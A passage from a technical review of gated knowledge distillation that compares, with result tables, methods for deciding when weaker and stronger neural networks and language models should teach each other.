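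A separate experiment in the paper compares ways of transferring knowledge and makes it possible to separate the two. For most of the alternatives, Xie and Du describe a better model teaching a worse one, or simply keep the rest of their method, so the gate was apparently still in place. Together, the two experiments give these errors on CIFAR-100:

| What the teacher transfers | Gate | DARTS | P-DARTS |
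|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | No | 18.25 | 16.72 |
| Predictions | Apparently yes | 18.30 | 16.62 |
| Group similarities | Yes | 17.61 | 15.82 |

Adding the gate to the transfer of predictions changed the error by +0.05 and −0.10 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Replacing predictions with group similarities lowered the error by 0.69 and 0.80 points. If the gate was active in the second row, nearly all of the improvement that Xie and Du credit to the gate came from transferring group similarities instead of predictions.

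The missing experiment would transfer group similarities without a gate, and it might show that gating matters more for that kind of knowledge. The evidence that the teaching as a whole helps is stronger. On 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduced the error from 22.16% to 20.57%, although raising it to 2 increased the error to 21.39%.

### Allowing a slightly worse model to teach

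A strict gate blocks the worse model from teaching even when the validation scores differ only slightly, though a model that is nearly as good may have learned different things. *Collective Knowledge Graph Completion with Mutual Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites Xie and Du's warning but uses a softer rule, which lets the worse model teach if its validation score is less than a set margin $\theta$ below the better model's. A margin of zero would give Xie and Du's rule, and a very large margin would remove the gate.

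Their models fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". A separate model trains on each language's graph, and another trains on a graph that merges all the languages. The validation score is the mean reciprocal rank. If a model ranks the right answer first, second and fourth on three questions, its score is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, or 0.58. With a margin of 0.05, models scoring 0.50 and 0.46 would teach each other, while a model scoring 0.40 could learn from the one at 0.50 but not teach it.

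The table shows test scores, multiplied by 100, before and after the models began to teach each other:

| Language | Single-language model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 31.3 → 48.1 | 49.9 → 51.3 |
| Japanese | 30.7 → 44.9 | 46.5 → 47.9 |
| Spanish | 27.9 → 38.0 | 39.1 → 40.6 |
| French | 29.5 → 40.6 | 40.9 → 42.8 |
| English | 26.9 → 31.8 | 32.3 → 33.3 |

The merged model was stronger in every language, and it still improved in all of them. Under a strict gate, the weaker models could not have taught it while it stayed ahead. Its gains therefore suggest that they taught it for part of the training, probably after they had caught up enough to come within the margin.

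Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not report a run without the margin or one with a strict gate. Unrestricted teaching might therefore have done just as well, or the merged model might have improved for another reason, such as further training.

### Learned weights instead of a gate

A gate usually sorts teachers into those that may teach and those that may not. Other methods give each peer a weight and adjust it during training. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, build a separate target for every network in a group. The target for network $a$ is a weighted average of all the networks' predictions, and the weight on network $b$ is

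$$\alpha_{ab} = \frac{\exp\big(L(h_a) \cdot E(h_b)\big)}{\sum_f \exp\big(L(h_a) \cdot E(h_f)\big)}$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the networks' internal representations of the image, and $L$ and $E$ are two transformations that the method learns. Because $L$ and $E$ differ, the weights don't have to be the same in both directions. A good network can give a poor one a small weight while the poor one gives it a large weight. One further network trains alongside the group, learns from the plain average of the group's predictions, and becomes the final model.

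Chen, Mei and colleagues measured the contribution of each part with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100:

| Weights within the group | Error of the final model |
|---|---|
| Learned, different in each direction | 25.63% |
| Learned, same in both directions | 26.05% |
| Equal | 26.35% |
| No teaching within the group | 26.71% |
| Random | 28.24% |

Teaching with equal weights reduced the error by 0.36 points, and learning the weights reduced it by a further 0.72. Allowing different weights in each direction, the property closest to a gate, accounts for 0.42 points. All the networks had the same architecture, so none was much weaker than the rest, and the experiment shows little about how the method would handle a very poor teacher.

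Learned weights can also stop the networks from teaching each other. The distillation loss is lowest when each network puts all its weight on itself, which resembles the closed gate in Xie and Du's single-set version. Chen, Mei and colleagues welcome some of this tendency because it keeps the networks different enough to have something to teach. Xie and Du object that learning the peer weights and the network weights on the same training data risks overfitting. In their architecture searches on CIFAR-100, this method had higher error than ungated distillation with all four search methods (for example, 18.69% against 18.37% with DARTS).

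Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Weighted Mutual Learning with Diversity-Driven Model Compression*, give each peer one weight, the same for every student. The peers are copies of one network with different amounts removed (pruned). The method alternates between training the networks under the current peer weights and adjusting those weights so that the peers' weighted combination fits the true labels better. The algorithm uses a single labelled dataset, so it appears to fit the peer weights on the same labels as the networks.

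As training went on, the weights of the two largest peers rose and those of the two smallest fell, with the smallest peer's falling fastest. Each update multiplies a weight by a positive number, so a peer's influence can shrink but never reach zero. ResNet18 reached 79.38% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with this method, compared with 77.54% with deep mutual learning and 77.09% when trained alone. Some of that gain comes from pruning and from layers the peers share, but the framework was clearly less accurate when the researchers ran it without the peer weights.

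Even with the weights, poor peers could reduce the largest network's accuracy. Removing less than 10% of the other three networks improved the largest one, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute to greater diversity. Removing more than 70% made the small networks much worse, and the largest network also lost accuracy.

### Pausing the stronger network

Mutual distillation can also work poorly for the weaker network if the stronger one gets too far ahead to be a useful teacher. *Switchable Online Knowledge Distillation* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called SwitOKD. Both networks start by teaching each other. When their predictions differ too much, SwitOKD freezes the stronger network while the weaker one continues to learn from it, and resumes training both when the difference has shrunk. It doesn't use a validation test.

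The gap $G$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' probabilities, and the method pauses the stronger network when $G$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. If $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the same kind of distance from the true label to the weaker and the stronger network's predictions,

$$\delta = d_s - e^{-d_t/(d_s+d_t)}\, d_t$$

Suppose the weaker network gives a picture of a car probabilities of 0.60 for "car", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.05 for "carrot". If the stronger network gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the gap is 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.51, so both keep training. If the stronger network instead gives 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, the threshold is still 0.51 but the gap is 0.60, so the stronger network pauses. Its probability for "car" is the same in both cases, so for a single image the rule responds to disagreement over the wrong answers, which a comparison of accuracies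 would miss.

Qian and colleagues tested the parts of the method with WRN-16-2 as the stronger network and ResNet-32 as the weaker one. ResNet-32 reached 73.47% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the full method and 72.91% when the stronger network never paused. It reached between 72.83% and 73.00% with fixed thresholds.

In another version, the stronger network trained only on the true labels and learned nothing from ResNet-32. Xie and Du's gate would normally block the stronger network from learning from the weaker one, and blocking this reduced ResNet-32's accuracy to 72.72%. Apparently, a stronger network can be a better teacher for a weaker one after learning from it. A gate may therefore harm the weaker model, a possibility that Xie and Du's argument leaves out.

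Pausing helped the weaker network more in some other pairs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a MobileNetV2 scored 50.98% alone, 55.70% with deep mutual learning and 58.71% with SwitOKD. Its stronger partner, ResNet-34, gained almost nothing from SwitOKD, scoring 63.31% compared with 63.18% alone and 64.49% with deep mutual learning. SwitOKD also reduced computation because a frozen network needs no updates, and in one comparison it cut training time from 13.4 hours to 9.8.

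A later comparison is less favourable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Decision-Making in Online Knowledge Distillation*, ran several methods again while developing their own. The table shows how many percentage points each network gained or lost on ImageNet compared with training alone:

| Stronger and weaker network | Stronger, mutual learning | Stronger, SwitOKD | Weaker, mutual learning | Weaker, SwitOKD |
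|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | −0.15 | −0.78 | +0.96 | +0.84 |
| ResNet-101, ResNet-18 | +0.18 | −0.34 | +1.28 | +1.20 |
| ResNet-101, ResNet-50 | +0.32 | +0.15 | +0.71 | +0.79 |
| ResNet-18, half-width MobileNetV2 | −1.43 | −1.62 | +1.72 | +1.45 |
| ResNet-50, MobileNetV1 | −0.94 | −1.58 | +2.32 | +2.26 |

SwitOKD was worse than plain mutual learning for every stronger network and for four of the five weaker ones. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because ResNet-101 trained alone reached 76.62% accuracy in one comparison and 77.85% in the other. The losses of about a point or more in the last two rows are harder to dismiss and support a gate for those pairs.

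On CIFAR-100, however, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that mutual learning improved the stronger network in all five pairs they tried. A strict gate would have prevented those gains. In the experiments described earlier, a weaker peer was also more likely to help on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. KDCL, by contrast, left the stronger network more accurate than training alone in all five ImageNet pairs in the table, but in only one of five on CIFAR-100.

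### Dropping a weak teacher once the student passes it

A model that will end up stronger than its teacher usually begins training with a much lower score. Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, use a small trained network to teach a larger one during this period. They freeze the small network, add its predictions to the larger network's loss, and reduce the weight of those predictions over time. Distillation stops once the larger network has matched or beaten the small one in two validation tests in a row. This is close to Xie and Du's rule, except that the teacher stays frozen and the gate can't reopen.

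Li and colleagues want to speed up training, so they count how many epochs (passes through the training data) a student needs to reach a chosen accuracy. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 student on ImageNet, taught by a ResNet-18 that scored 70.73%. The target accuracy was 65%, and each of the three rows covers a standard algorithm for updating a network's weights.

| Training algorithm | Speed-up in epochs | Best accuracy without teacher | Best accuracy with teacher |
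|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.62× | 76.52% | 76.81% |
| AdamW | 2.86× | 77.19% | 77.72% |
| Muon | 4.75× | 77.11% | 77.11% |

In the fastest case, the student needed 4 epochs instead of 19. The best accuracy rose in seven of the 11 image classification experiments, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The method also sped up training for object detection by a factor of up to 1.67 and for image generation by up to 2.67. These speed-ups don't include the computation needed to train the teacher and run it alongside the student.

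The stopping rule can't have produced the classification speed-ups, because every target accuracy was below the teacher's own. When a student reaches 65%, for example, it has not yet passed a teacher at 70.73%, so distillation is still under way. Li and colleagues compare training curves with and without the rule and conclude that it avoids outdated guidance late in training. But gradually reducing the teacher's weight serves the same purpose, so the rule may add little.

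Some weak teachers also slowed training from the start. With MobileNetV3-Small, a still smaller network, as the teacher, ResNet-50 needed 37 epochs to reach 65% instead of 19. A trained network of any size should beat an untrained one on validation, so a gate based on scores would have accepted this teacher. Li and colleagues found that its predictions were much less certain than ResNet-18's. The student learned to match them more closely, but they contained too little information to speed up its training. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher whose accuracy is at least 85% of what the student would reach alone. Applying that rule requires a reasonable estimate of the student's final accuracy before training begins.

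## Choosing the teacher separately for each example

A gate on the whole model turns a comparison over thousands of examples into a single decision. Suppose the stronger of two models classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, the weaker one classifies 700 correctly, and both are right about 660. The weaker model is right about 40 photographs that the stronger one gets wrong. A gate that lets only the stronger model teach discards those 40 answers. Ungated distillation passes them on, along with the weaker model's wrong answers to the 140 photographs that only the stronger model gets right. Choosing the better teacher for each photograph every time would give 840 correct answers, more than either model alone.

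The 40 photographs are the weaker model's complementary knowledge, here 4%. A comparison of accuracies can't detect it. If $k$ is the share of examples that only the teacher gets right and $h$ is the share that only the student gets right, then

$$\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{student's accuracy} = k - h$$

A teacher that is ten points weaker may have $k = 4\%$ and $h = 14\%$, or $k = 0$ and $h = 10\%$. The optimal-weight formula for forecasts doesn't solve this problem either, because it gives each model one weight for all examples.

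### How much a weaker model knows

*Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) measured complementary knowledge in 466 random pairs drawn from 301 public ImageNet models of varying design, size and accuracy. Weaker teachers had less complementary knowledge, but the amount levelled off at around 2%, even for teachers up to 20 points less accurate than their students. A network with random weights had only about 0.03%.

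By the formula above, if a teacher is 20 points weaker than its student and has 2% complementary knowledge, the student is right and the teacher wrong on 22% of all images. A student that copied this teacher on every image would face eleven harmful disagreements for every useful one.

Some of the 2% is probably luck, because retraining the same network from new random weights also changes some of its answers. Comparing against a random network rules out blind guessing but not this kind of luck. Roth and colleagues found better evidence that the knowledge is real: it was concentrated in a few classes, especially when the teacher was weak, and those classes tended to be related in meaning. A weak model may therefore have a small area of expertise. The pattern could also arise partly because related classes are easy to confuse, so any two models disagree about them more often.

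### Copying the teacher only where it does better

Roth and colleagues' method starts from two trained models and freezes the teacher. It also keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was at the start. For each training image, the method compares the probabilities that the teacher and the frozen copy give to the true class. The student learns from whichever is higher. Write $t_i$, $s_i$ and $q_i$ for the predictions of the teacher, the frozen copy and the student in training, and $y_i$ for the true class of image $i$. The loss over $n$ images is

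$$L = \frac{T^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,D(q_i, t_i) + (1-m_i)\,D(q_i, s_i)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions at temperature $T$, and $m_i$ is 1 if $t_i(y_i) > s_i(y_i)$ and 0 otherwise. The frozen copy is there to prevent forgetting. Without it, changes that the student makes to match the teacher on some images could spoil its answers to others.

Three invented predictions for photographs of a car show how the rule works:

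| Frozen copy: car, truck, carrot | Teacher: car, truck, carrot | Student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Teacher |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | Frozen copy |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | Teacher |

The last row shows a flaw in the rule. The student is right and the teacher is wrong, but the rule selects the teacher because it gives "car" slightly more probability.

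Roth and colleagues paired each of 20 students with each of 20 teachers and ran all 400 transfers on a tenth of ImageNet. They counted a transfer as a success if the student's accuracy rose at all. The median student gained from 32.5% of its teachers with plain distillation and from 92.5% with the per-example gate.

Not all of that difference was due to the gate. Another method in the same experiment succeeded with 80% of teachers without a gate. It slowed forgetting by mixing each new version of the student's weights into a slowly changing average. Much of the damage from plain distillation was therefore forgetting, which a student can avoid without choosing among examples. When the teacher was much stronger than the student, however, averaging limited the student's improvement far more than the gate did.

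The next experiment used all of ImageNet, with eight students and four teachers. The table shows two of the students, ConvNeXt (84.57% accurate) and PiT-B (82.44%). The last column shows results for a version of the gate that doesn't use labels.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy minus student's | Plain distillation | Gate with labels | Gate without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | +0.62 | +0.41 | +0.44 | +0.38 |
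| ConvNeXt | −4.80 | −1.10 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| ConvNeXt | −5.48 | −1.57 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| PiT-B | +2.75 | +1.42 | +0.86 | +1.59 |
| PiT-B | −2.67 | −0.24 | +0.31 | +0.43 |
| PiT-B | −3.35 | −0.74 | +0.31 | +0.45 |

Plain distillation made the student worse in 16 of the 32 pairs, while the gate with labels did so in only one, by 0.05 points. Xie and Du's rule would also have avoided the losses from weaker teachers, but it would have given up the gains from them, which are small. ConvNeXt improved by 0.26 points with a teacher 4.8 points weaker, far less than the complementary knowledge that such a teacher typically has. However, the gate with labels reduced PiT-B's gain from its best teacher by 0.56 points compared with plain distillation.

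Gains from several teachers can accumulate if the student learns from them one after another. PiT-B gained 1.04 points from three teachers in sequence, compared with 0.86 from the best of them alone. Each further teacher added less because the student was forgetting more of its original training. Starting with the strongest teacher tended to increase this forgetting.

### Choosing by confidence

The gate without labels compares the highest probability that each model gives to any class, and the student learns from the more confident model. Its results in the table are about as good as those of the gate with labels, and usually better for PiT-B. The teacher must therefore contribute something to the improvement. The results with labels would not show this on their own, because that gate always picks the prediction closer to the true label, and the labels could account for most of the gain.

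Roth and colleagues checked how well the choice worked on images that only one of the two models got right. The student learned from the teacher on 72% of the images that only the teacher got right, and on 9% of those that only the student got right. They use these figures to explain why results varied more without labels, so the figures describe choosing the teacher by confidence.

At these rates, the student receives $0.72k$ useful corrections and $0.09h$ harmful ones, so harmful corrections outnumber useful ones once $h$ is more than eight times $k$. With $k$ at 2%, that happens when the teacher is more than 14 points weaker than the student. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same for very weak teachers, but the teachers on full ImageNet were at most 5.5 points weaker than their students. Confidence is also a less reliable guide for language models, which are often confident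 when they are wrong.

### Letting both models learn

In Roth and colleagues' method the teacher never improves. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2025), in *Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models*, made the exchange mutual with a method called Bi-KD. Both models are already trained, and both continue to train. For every batch of images, the procedure works as follows:

1. It computes both models' predictions.
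2. For each image, it makes the model that gives the true class more probability the teacher.
3. It updates both models on the true labels, and also updates the student on each image to match the teacher.

The losses for one image are

$$L_1 = L_{CE}(p_1, y) + m_2\,D(p_1, p_2)$$

$$L_2 = L_{CE}(p_2, y) + m_1\,D(p_2, p_1)$$

where $m_1$ is 1 if the first model is the teacher and 0 if it is the student, and $m_2$ is the reverse. These are the losses of deep mutual learning with one of the two directions switched off for each image. In the earlier example of that method, the worse network pulled the better one away from the right answer. Under Bi-KD the worse network has no influence on the better one for that image, but still learns from it.

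The method also needs a stop-gradient, which treats the teacher's prediction as a constant when computing the update. Without it, training could reduce the disagreement by making the teacher more like the student. The teacher for a given image can change between passes through the data, whereas in the one-way method the choice depends on two frozen models and so stays fixed.

Jain and colleagues tested 11 pairs of models on ImageNet, and all 22 improved. They also ran the one-way gate in both directions for every pair, and Bi-KD gave the larger gain in 19 of the 22 comparisons. The table shows the results for three vision transformers, ViT-B, ViT-S and ViT-T, which have 87, 22 and 6 million parameters and initial accuracies of 79.2%, 78.8% and 75.5%.

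| Model | Partner | Gain, one-way gate | Gain, Bi-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ViT-T | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| ViT-B | ViT-S | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| ViT-S | ViT-T | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| ViT-S | ViT-B | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| ViT-T | ViT-B | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| ViT-T | ViT-S | 0.72 | 0.95 |

ViT-B and ViT-S each gained more from the tiny ViT-T than from the other. Jain and colleagues conclude that small models can capture things that larger ones miss. But with the one-way gate, both models gained more from the stronger partner. If ViT-T simply had more to teach, both should have gained more from it with the one-way gate too.

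Some of the gains may also come from further training on the labels. Bi-KD trains both models on the true labels for 20 more epochs, while the one-way method has no separate label loss. The paper does not compare Bi-KD with a model trained for those 20 epochs without a partner. Two results make this omission important. DINOv2, which was first trained on unlabeled images, gained between 1.38 and 1.59 points from each of four partners whose accuracies ranged from 78.9% to 84.3%, so the gain may not come mainly from the partner. ViT-B reached 80.54% after training with ViT-T, more than the 80.27% from averaging the two original models' predictions. However, Jain and colleagues found that adding a label loss to the one-way method made it worse, which is some evidence against this explanation.

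The method also works on tasks other than classification if the model with the lower loss on an example becomes the teacher. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the stronger model's score on the standard overlap measure rose from 51.33 to 51.77, and the weaker model's rose from 47.70 to 48.45.

*Unified Wisdom* (Tambat et al., 2025) replaced the fixed rule with a small coordinator network that learns how to guide the exchange, using each student's performance and the characteristics of each example. The students also have a larger teacher. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.5% on CIFAR-100 and 2% on Tiny ImageNet, and the larger students benefited from the smaller ones.

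### What the exchange uses up

Jain and colleagues sorted the ImageNet validation images by whether the original ViT-S and ViT-T were right. They describe three cases:

| Case | Before Bi-KD | After Bi-KD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student both right | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Teacher right, student wrong | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Both wrong | 16.6% | About the same |

They leave out the case in the last row of the car table, where the teacher is wrong and the student is right. ViT-S classified 78.8% of the images correctly and ViT-T 75.5%. Both were right on 70.9%, so only ViT-S was right on 7.9% and only ViT-T on 4.6%, for a total of 12.5%. The middle row therefore contains every image that exactly one model got right, including any for which the rule would pick the wrong model as teacher.

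The models improved mostly by learning to get images right that their partner already got right, and made little progress on those that both got wrong. For 83.4% of the images, at least one model was right before the exchange, and that share hardly changed. The share that only ViT-T got right fell from 4.6% to roughly 3.3% after training, so ViT-T had less left to teach.

The models' internal features also became more alike. Jain and colleagues measured this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in which two sets of features vary together. The average correlation over the top 100 directions rose from 0.677 to 0.749. They regard this closer agreement as a benefit, but it is also a drawback if the exchange is meant to continue or if an engineer wants to average the two models' predictions afterwards.

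New partners can give a model more to learn from. CoaT-lite-mini, a network with 11 million parameters, gained 0.38 points when paired with one other model, 0.46 when a third model joined and 0.57 when DINOv2 joined as a fourth.

### The comparison uses training labels

Unlike a validation gate, a per-example gate has to compare the models on the examples the student will train on, so the comparison isn't a held-out test. The ImageNet models had also trained on those images before the exchange began.

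Memorisation can therefore make a model look like a good teacher. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) gives an extreme case. Its teachers are models for tabular data that predict from labelled rows supplied as input. On a dataset with five classes, such a teacher typically spread its probability over two or three classes for a new row, but gave the true class more than 99.9% for a row already among its inputs. A per-example gate would nearly always choose this model over one that had never seen the row, regardless of which was better on new data.

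A related problem is that a wrong label can make the gate choose the wrong teacher. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". One model has memorised the label and gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, while the other correctly gives "cat" 0.90. The gate makes the first model the teacher, so the second model learns the mistake from it as well as from the label. A comparison on held-out data with correct labels would favour the second model if it consistently gave the correct answer in such cases.

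Cross-fitting reduces the problem of memorisation. As in cross-validation, the engineer divides the training data into parts, and the prediction for each example comes from a teacher trained only on the other parts. Dao and colleagues showed that this reduces the harm from a teacher that overfits, although a teacher that is too simple can still mislead the student. *Pocket Foundation Models* used five parts and found no measurable difference in the students with three or ten. Both papers use cross-fitting to produce soft labels, but an engineer could also use the same predictions to choose between teachers. Cross-fitting wouldn't correct wrong labels, and for large models it would take a lot of compute, because every model would have to be trained several times.

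Memorisation did not cancel the benefits in the ImageNet experiments, where nearly all the students became more accurate on validation images. Memorisation is a greater risk when the models have memorised different data or one has memorised much more than the other.

### Teaching with altered examples

*Cooperative Knowledge Distillation* (Livanos, Davidson and Wong, 2024) uses a stricter rule for choosing the teacher. One model may teach another about an example only if it classifies the example correctly and the other doesn't. This rules out the flaw in the car table.

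The method teaches the student through altered examples rather than by having it copy the teacher's probabilities. It looks for the smallest change to the example that raises the teacher's probability for the true class halfway to 1, for instance from 0.6 to 0.8. It then adds the altered example to the student's training data with the true label and retrains the student. Because only examples pass between the models, one can be a neural network and the other a decision tree.

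In one experiment, Livanos and colleagues trained two networks to predict whether a used car cost more than $20,000, each on listings from a different website, and tested them on listings from a third. The stronger network gave the weaker one 18,923 altered examples, and the weaker one gave back 1,613. The weaker network improved from 60.98% to 68.68% and the stronger one from 86.04% to 87.74%. A whole-model gate would have blocked the 1,613 examples because the weaker network initially scored 25 points lower.

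Part of the gain may come from more varied training data. When the researchers added artificial examples from a separate generator, with no teaching between the networks, accuracy rose to 65.13% for the weaker network and 86.58% for the stronger one. Those increases are about half of the weaker network's gain from the exchange and a third of the stronger one's. Training on both websites' listings together gave 67.01% and 84.43%, so the exchange did better than sharing the data.

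The websites' listings did not overlap, so every example was new to one of the two networks. The test of a student's weakness is therefore fairer than on ImageNet when the example comes from the other network's website. But a network can still qualify as a teacher by memorising its own listings.

The method did less well against simpler distillation in a test with ten image classifiers. Each was trained with only a twentieth of the usual examples of one type of clothing, a different type for each. Exchanging altered examples raised the median accuracy from 76% to 79%, or to 83% after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Using ordinary distillation as a first stage of training gave 86%.

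### Large and small language models with private data

Organisations that can't share their data can still train models together by exchanging predictions or weights, an approach called federated learning. *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used a per-example gate in this setting. A server held LLaMa2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and four clients held smaller models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion. For most tasks, the researchers split the training data into five equal parts, one public and one private to each client.

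In every round, each client trains its small model on its private data and sends the server the model's predictions and losses on the public examples. For each example, the server finds the small model with the lowest loss, and the large model learns from it only if that loss is below its own. Suppose the small models' losses on one example are 0.9, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.7, and the large model's is 0.6. The large model then learns from the second small model. If this reduces the large model's loss to 0.5, the large model then teaches the other three small models but not the second, whose loss is still lower.

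The models split text into tokens differently, so the method first matches each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other model's vocabulary. The loss gives 90% of the weight to the true labels and 10% to the selected teacher.

The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks. OPT-1.3B is one of the small models.

| Task | Large model, untrained on the task | Large model, FedMKT | Large model, trained on all the data | OPT-1.3B, private data only | OPT-1.3B, FedMKT |
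|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63.2 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 62.5 | 65.7 |
| WIC | 50.3 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 58.6 | 60.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 69.3 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 57.9 | 59.6 |

On CommonsenseQA, all four small models scored higher after private training than the large model did before any, so a whole-model gate would also have let them teach at first. On ARC-Easy, they all scored lower.

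The large model's improvement is weak evidence that the gate works, because the model started with no training on the task and most of its loss came from true labels. Fan and colleagues did not compare it with a large model trained on the public labels alone, or with one taught by the small models without selection. The small models' improvement is also hard to attribute to the gate, because FedMKT trained them on public labels that the comparison models never saw.

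One comparison does test whether the large model should learn too. With a single client, the small model did better in seven of eight cases when the large model trained alongside it than when the large model stayed fixed, though some differences were tiny. A small LLaMa2 model scored 61.0 on RTE with joint training and 57.0 with a fixed teacher, while OPT-1.3B, the exception, scored 63.2 and 64.3. The large model's training included true labels, so it may have become a better teacher without any help from the small one.

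In the first round, FedMKT's comparison is close to a held-out test. The clients have trained only on private data and the large model has not trained on the task, so the public examples are new to all of them unless they appeared in earlier pretraining. From the second round on, every model has trained on those examples, so models that memorised them begin to do better in the comparison.

Two-way training between large and small language models can also work without a gate of this kind. In *A Structure-Agnostic Co-Tuning Framework for LLMs and SLMs in Cloud-Edge Systems*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) passed knowledge in both directions through intermediate models on every example, and kept a loss on the true labels. They report that this beat earlier methods by an average of 5.38% in overlap with reference answers and 4.88% in exact matches.

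*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) provides evidence from one-way training that choosing the teacher for each example can itself help language models. For each prompt, it took answers from three teachers and selected the ones whose steps were already most probable under the student model. Training on the selected answers gave better results than training on all the answers from the best single teacher, even though the selection did not check whether an answer was correct.

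## Gated teaching between language models

Most gates that researchers proposed for language models in 2026 control on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) notes that it often gives only one reward, at the end of the answer. On-policy distillation gives a signal at every token, but like other forms of distillation, it rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not the answer is right.

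### How a confident mistake gets through

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) defines the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the student's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's distributions over the next token. This is the reverse KL divergence. Computing it over a whole vocabulary is expensive, so engineers often use only the tokens that are most probable under the student, or only the token the student actually wrote. In the last case the signal is $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student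 gives it 0.5, the signal is −2.30.

Reverse KL tends to filter out a teacher's rare mistakes but pass on its usual ones. In the earlier experiment with a planted error, students never picked up a fault that appeared in 2.25% of the teacher's answers. But suppose the teacher solves a type of problem by a wrong method 70% of the time and by a right one 30% of the time, and the student can learn only one method. The student's divergence is $\log(1/0.7) = 0.36$ if it always uses the wrong method and $\log(1/0.3) = 1.20$ if it always uses the right one, so minimising the loss leads it to the wrong method. Always using a method that the teacher used only 2.25% of the time would give a divergence of 3.79.

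*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the teacher's token scores don't show whether a half-written answer can still reach the right result. The teacher and student may agree closely on every step of an answer that turns out to be wrong. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's scores as a kind of reward that researchers have to check for reliability on the student's own answers.

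### Two models that criticise each other's answers

Of the language-model gates, on-policy co-distillation (OPCoD) is the most similar to Xie and Du's method, because each model can teach the other and results on a held-out test determine which model teaches. Byeon and colleagues, who developed OPCoD, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-8B, one each on physics, chemistry and materials science, and trained them in pairs on questions from both models' subjects.

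The tutor in OPCoD reads the student's answer and writes a short critique that doesn't give away the solution, instead of scoring tokens. The student model then acts as its own teacher. It computes new token probabilities for its original answer with the critique in its prompt, along with one of its own correct answers if it has any. The student then trains to match those probabilities without seeing the critique, so a misleading critique can spoil the training targets.

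At the start of each round, both models answer 60 held-out questions, 16 times each. Let $s_d^i$ be model $i$'s score in subject $d$ and $s_d^*$ the better of the two models' scores. A model's total relative shortfall is

$$\Delta^i = \sum_d \frac{s_d^* - s_d^i}{s_d^*}$$

and a model with a shortfall above 0.2 writes no critiques in that round. Its partner then trains on its own correct answers alone. The published starting scores come from the test set rather than the held-out questions, but they illustrate how the gate works. In the physics–chemistry pair, the physics student has the best physics score, so its shortfall comes entirely from chemistry: $(56.3 - 37.3)/56.3 = 0.34$.

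| Pair | Student | Scores in the pair's two subjects | Shortfall | Teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics–chemistry | Physics | 51.6, 37.3 | 0.34 | No |
| Physics–chemistry | Chemistry | 48.6, 56.3 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Chemistry–materials | Chemistry | 56.3, 56.1 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Chemistry–materials | Materials | 37.6, 65.1 | 0.33 | No |
| Materials–physics | Materials | 65.1, 48.1 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Materials–physics | Physics | 56.0, 51.6 | 0.14 | Yes |

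In the materials–physics pair, the physics student has the lower average but may still teach, which Xie and Du's rule would forbid if it used the average score. OPCoD's gate is strict in another respect. Byeon and colleagues give an example in which one model scores 100 in the first subject and 70 in the second, while the other scores 70 and 100. Both have a shortfall of 0.3, so neither teaches, although each is much better than the other in one subject. Byeon and colleagues justify this by arguing that a student already has better answers of its own in its stronger subject.

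After 100 training steps, both models had improved in both subjects in all three pairs. Scores in the second subject rose by between 7 and 22 points. The table shows each student's score in its home subject, the one it started out strongest in:

| Student (partner) | Start | Self-distillation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | OPCoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (physics) | 65.1 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
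| Physics (materials) | 51.6 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
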